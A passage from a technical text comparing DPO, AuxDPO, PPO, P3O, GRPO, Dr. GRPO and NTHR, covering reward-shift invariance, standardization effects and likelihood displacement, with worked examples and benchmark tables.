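The same condition applies to DPO's central step, replacing the reward with a policy. Maximum likelihood doesn't depend on how the candidates are labelled, so if every candidate reward, up to a prompt-level shift, corresponds to exactly one available policy, searching over the policies finds the best-fitting reward's policy. When some of those policies are missing, the search covers only part of the rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the available reward whose preference probabilities are closest to the raters', with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

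Their example has three responses, which are equally likely at the start, and a model with a single parameter θ. The responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the model gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It can therefore raise the second response relative to the third only by lowering the first. With β = 1, the outcomes are:

| Training | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 0 | Average reward |
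|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare rewards 1 and 0 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare rewards 1 and 2 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
| RLHF with an accurate reward function | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

In the first DPO case, raters prefer the response with reward 1 to the one with reward 0 in 73% of comparisons. The model can match this rate only with θ = 1, which makes the best response the least likely. The best response loses probability while a worse one gains it, unlike in ordinary likelihood displacement. More data would not help, because the example already assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization.

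Two-stage RLHF avoids this because it fits the reward separately, then searches for the best policy the model can represent. The starting policy is one of the candidates and has no KL penalty, so any policy that scores higher on the full objective must have at least as high an average reward. This protection depends on an accurate reward function, since one with too few parameters would have to compromise between pairs in the same way.

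Gopalan and colleagues' method, AuxDPO, adds a trainable offset to the score of each labelled response. A penalty discourages offsets that would change the policy RLHF finds, so in the example the responses with rewards 1 and 2 must have the same offset. Up to a constant, the true rewards then equal the implicit rewards for θ = −½ plus offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0. AuxDPO can therefore fit every comparison exactly, whichever pairs are most common. But its derivation relies on an approximation of RLHF near the starting policy that is accurate only for large β. At β = 1, RLHF's solution is close to θ = −1 rather than −½. At β = 10, the values of θ from AuxDPO and RLHF differ by about 5%.

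Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, before training on UltraFeedback. After training, it scored 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's gain is large, but it doesn't show that DPO was limited by too few parameters, because free offsets can also absorb noisy or unhelpful labels, weakening those labels' effect on the model.

A model with eight billion parameters has far more parameters than UltraFeedback has responses, so a shortage of parameters is unlikely on the labelled responses. If the gradients of those responses' log-probabilities are linearly independent, a small change in the parameters can produce any set of small changes in their scores. Only zero offsets then satisfy AuxDPO's condition exactly on the training data, and any nonzero offsets exist only because the method enforces the condition with a penalty.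 There is a shortage over the set of all possible responses, which vastly outnumber the parameters.

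## PPO, P3O and GRPO: invariance when the reward is a number

Two-stage RLHF trains the policy on numbers from a separate reward model. Because that model learns only from comparisons, its rewards include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. The constant doesn't affect the KL-regularized optimum, so it can do harm only by affecting how the policy is optimized.

### A value function that has to learn the constant

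Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the usual algorithm for RLHF's second stage, samples a response and compares its reward with a prediction. The prediction comes from a *value function* V, a second network that learns what reward to expect. For a response of one token, the comparison is

advantage = r(x, y) − V(x)

PPO raises a response's probability if its advantage is positive and lowers it if its advantage is negative. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses this behavior to show that PPO is not invariant to a prompt-level shift in reward. Suppose V(x) is 2 and two responses have rewards of 3 and 1, so their advantages are 1 and −1. If both rewards rise by 10 and V(x) stays the same, the advantages become 11 and 9, and PPO raises the probability of the worse response too. The old advantages return only once V(x) also rises by 10, which V has to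 learn from samples.

In a longer response, the reward arrives at the last token, and PPO spreads it backwards with a discount γ and a decay factor λ. Adding c to the reward changes the advantage of a token k places before the end by (λγ)ᵏ · c. The published formula has one more factor of λγ, which doesn't affect the argument. If λγ is 0.95 and c is 10, the last token's advantage changes by 10 and that of a token 50 places earlier by about 0.8. Adding a constant therefore also changes how the update is spread over the response.

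The proposed alternative, P3O, samples two responses to each prompt. The ordinary policy gradient is the average of r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) over the model's own responses. Subtracting the model's average reward, using the second response to estimate that average, and then averaging over both orders of the pair gives

average of ½ · (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) · ∇log(π(y₁|x)/π(y₂|x))

A prompt-level shift in reward cancels in every update. For a given pair, this gradient has the same direction as DPO's, but it is weighted by the difference in reward, while DPO's is weighted by βσ(−m). DPO is also invariant to the shift when a reward model labels freshly sampled pairs, because the probability of each label, σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), depends only on the difference in reward.

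### Invariant on average, but not at each step

The theorem about PPO holds "given the same initialization of V". If V started c(x) higher at every token and there were no discounting, PPO's first update would stay the same.

Adding a constant c to the reward does not change the average update before clipping, even if V stays the same. The constant adds c · ∇log π(y|x) to the update from each response, and ∇log π(y|x) averages to zero over the model's own responses because the probabilities always sum to one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give this standard derivation in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

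Individual updates can still change a lot. Suppose a model gives response A with probability 0.8 and response B with probability 0.2, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of A. Suppose also that B is the better response and V is zero. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B.

| Rewards of A and B | Update if A is sampled | Update if B is sampled | Average | Standard deviation |
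|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.16 | 0.32 |
| 10 and 11 | 2 | −8.8 | −0.16 | 4.32 |

The average update lowers the probability of A by the same amount in both rows. With the shift, however, four in five samples change it in the wrong direction, and the noise is more than 13 times as large. An imperfect value function removes only part of this noise.

Clipping can also change the average. PPO stops raising the probability of a response with a positive advantage once it has risen by a set fraction, and stops lowering the probability of one with a negative advantage once it has fallen by that fraction, so a shift that changes the sign of an advantage changes which limit applies.

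Wu and colleagues compared the methods on Reddit summaries and the HH dialogues. On the dialogues, GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's in 57% of comparisons. DPO reached about the same reward as P3O but moved further from the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 12.0 compared with 9.8. These results don't isolate the effect of invariance, because P3O also drops the value function and treats the whole response as one action.

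### Standardizing rewards within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, replaces the value function with a comparison among samples. It draws a group of G responses to each prompt and gives every token of response i the advantage

(rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / SD

where SD is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Any constant in the rewards is also in their mean, so it cancels exactly. Any positive factor is also in SD.

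| Four rewards | Mean | SD | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 6 | 3 | 1.87 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
| 11, 12, 13, 16 | 13 | 1.87 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
| 5, 10, 15, 30 | 15 | 9.35 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3.001 | 3.00025 | 0.0004 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

Adding 10 to every reward in a group or multiplying them all by 5 doesn't change GRPO's advantages. When all the rewards are equal, the formula gives 0/0, which GRPO treats as zero, so the group contributes no gradient from the reward. Raising one of four equal rewards by 0.001 produces the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. If that 0.001 is noise in a reward model, GRPO trains on it as strongly as on a difference of 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can make gradients unstable.

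The problem depends on where the rewards come from. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, near-ties can't occur, and the smallest nonzero SD for a group of eight is 0.33.

### The policy that GRPO aims for

Since GRPO's KL penalty is a separate term, doubling the rewards no longer has the same effect as halving β. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) works out the consequences, ignoring clipping, by looking for stationary policies, which further GRPO training would leave unchanged.

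For groups of two, the advantages are always 1 for the response with the higher reward and −1 for the other, unless they tie, so any increasing transformation of the reward, such as cubing it, has no effect. GRPO then increases the probability of beating a response from the current policy, so its reward term matches the one in methods that learn from pairwise comparisons. IPO's objective also uses the probability of winning, but against a response from a fixed policy. For very large groups, GRPO's reward term becomes the average reward divided by the reward's standard deviation under the current policy, so the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards matter again.

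In both cases, a response that keeps some probability satisfies

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) / (1 − a(y)/β)

where a(y) is the average advantage of y in groups drawn from π. This replaces the factor exp(r/β) in RLHF. The new form comes from GRPO's penalty, which estimates the usual KL divergence but has the gradient of the divergence with the two policies swapped, KL(π_ref ‖ π). With the usual KL penalty, the exponential returns. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, show that each round of training with very large groups then aims for π_ref · exp(a/β), up to normalization, where a is the reward standardized under the previous round's policy.

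Suppose a question has two answers, the better one has a reference probability of 0.2, and β is 0.04, the default that Vojnovic and Yun cite from a popular training library.

| Gap in reward | RLHF | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | 96.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 24.3% | 96.8% | 99.9% |

*Probability of the better answer at the optimum or stationary policy*

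When the rewards of two responses differ by only 0.01, RLHF hardly moves the policy, while GRPO moves it as far as it would for a difference of 1. GRPO's behavior suits a checker that only marks answers right or wrong, but not a learned reward model, whose small differences may be errors.

Vojnovic and Yun describe dividing by SD as an effective penalty of β · SD in the limit of large groups. As the policy concentrates on one answer, SD shrinks, and so does the penalty's weight relative to the reward. Subtracting the mean without dividing by SD, and using the usual KL penalty, recovers RLHF's objective except for a factor of 1 − 1/G on the reward. This version is still invariant to shifts but not to scale.

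### Dr. GRPO and the case against dividing

Liu and colleagues object that the original GRPO loss divides by the SD and also divides each response's sum over tokens by the response's length. If two wrong answers have an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Dividing by length therefore weakens the penalty per token for long wrong answers and strengthens the push per token for short correct ones.

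Offline losses such as SimPO can define the score as an average over tokens. Here the objective is already fixed as the average reward, whose gradient sums over tokens, so dividing by each response's length changes the gradient. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's published objective doesn't contain it.

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") divides by a constant instead of the response length, and it doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Its advantage is rᵢ minus the group mean. Multiplying this by G/(G − 1), where G is the group size, gives the advantage used in an older method, which subtracts the average of the other rewards from each reward.

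Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition maths questions with GRPO and Dr. GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward levelled off, while Dr. GRPO held their length down. On five maths benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter and its accuracy was similar. Liu and colleagues conclude that the growing length of answers in this kind of training, often taken as a sign of better reasoning, comes partly from the loss. The comparison changed both divisions at once, so it gives little information about the effect of dividing by SD alone.

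Their objection to SD is that it gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate this weight exactly for right-or-wrong rewards. Let ḡ⁺ and ḡ⁻ be the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the correct and wrong responses in a group. Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and the division by length, the update is

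GRPO: SD · (ḡ⁺ − ḡ⁻)

Dr. GRPO: SD² · (ḡ⁺ − ḡ⁻)

| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO's weight | Dr. GRPO's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Both methods give the largest weight to evenly split groups. A group with one correct answer gets 66% of that maximum under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. Whether the difference is a bias depends on the goal. For large groups, Dr. GRPO follows the gradient of the average success rate p, while GRPO follows that of 2 arcsin √p, which rises more steeply near 0 and 1. Under GRPO, an improvement at a success rate of 5% therefore counts 2.3 times as much as an equal improvement at 50%.

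Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 prompts, replacing the language model with one adjustable success probability per prompt. The average success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts rose to 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. Step size may explain part of this gap, because SD is at most 0.5, which makes Dr. GRPO's steps at most half as large as GRPO's at the same learning rate.

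Neither method learns from a group whose answers are all correct or all wrong. Bay and Yearick estimate from Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on about 216,000 maths problems that this happens in 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64. DAPO, another variant, discards such groups and samples replacements.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a small test in which the choice made little difference. The test used a one-billion-parameter language model trained on GSM8K for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% with two random seeds, compared with 52.6% for a single run of the standard method. The larger lead, 1.8 points, is close to the 1.5-point difference between seeds, and 80 steps may be too few to reveal a difference between the methods.

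### Lazy likelihood displacement

Subtracting the mean makes the advantages in a group sum to zero, so the total push on correct responses equals the total push against wrong ones. DPO has the same balance, and with it the same risk of displacement. From Bay and Yearick's formula, one small GRPO step changes the average log-probability of the correct responses in proportion to

‖ḡ⁺‖² − ḡ⁺·ḡ⁻

This is the gradient entanglement condition, applied to group averages instead of single responses. If the correct and wrong responses have similar gradients, the probability of the correct ones rises only slightly or falls.

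Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, observed this and named it *lazy likelihood displacement*. Their definition covers any correct response whose log-probability falls, or rises by less than a small amount ε. They sampled eight answers to each maths question, kept the questions with both right and wrong answers, and took one GRPO step on each question separately, starting from the same model each time. Correct answers lost probability on a significant share of the questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and often gained very little with two Qwen models.

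Setting all negative advantages to zero made the gains several times as large on many questions. It made them smaller on some, so penalizing wrong answers can also help the correct ones.

Gains tended to be smallest when the wrong answers were nearly right. One question asked how many odd primes are below 30. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly, but left out 29 when counting the odd ones and got 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalizes every token of that answer equally, including the correct steps it shares with the right answers. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools and identifies low-probability wrong responses as a second cause.

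Deng and colleagues' remedy, NTHR, weakens the penalty on selected tokens in wrong responses. It scores each token by how similar its hidden embedding and prediction error are to those of tokens in the correct responses, much as the CHES score does for whole responses. If the score exceeds a threshold, NTHR multiplies the token's advantage by a factor below 1. In the one-step tests, this gave correct answers larger gains than reducing the penalty on the same number of random tokens. NTHR acts after GRPO has standardized the rewards, so it keeps the invariance to shift and scale, but the pushes on correct and wrong responses are no longer equal and opposite.

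| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

*Average accuracy over five maths benchmarks*

The gains are consistent but come from few questions. For the 3B model, NTHR added 12.5 points on AMC, which is five questions, but lost 1.0 point on MATH500 and 3.1 on the Olympiad benchmark. Ignoring wrong answers lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average to 39.8, below ordinary GRPO, even though it usually raised the probability of correct answers more. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) likewise recommends adjusting the penalty token by token rather than training only on correct answers.
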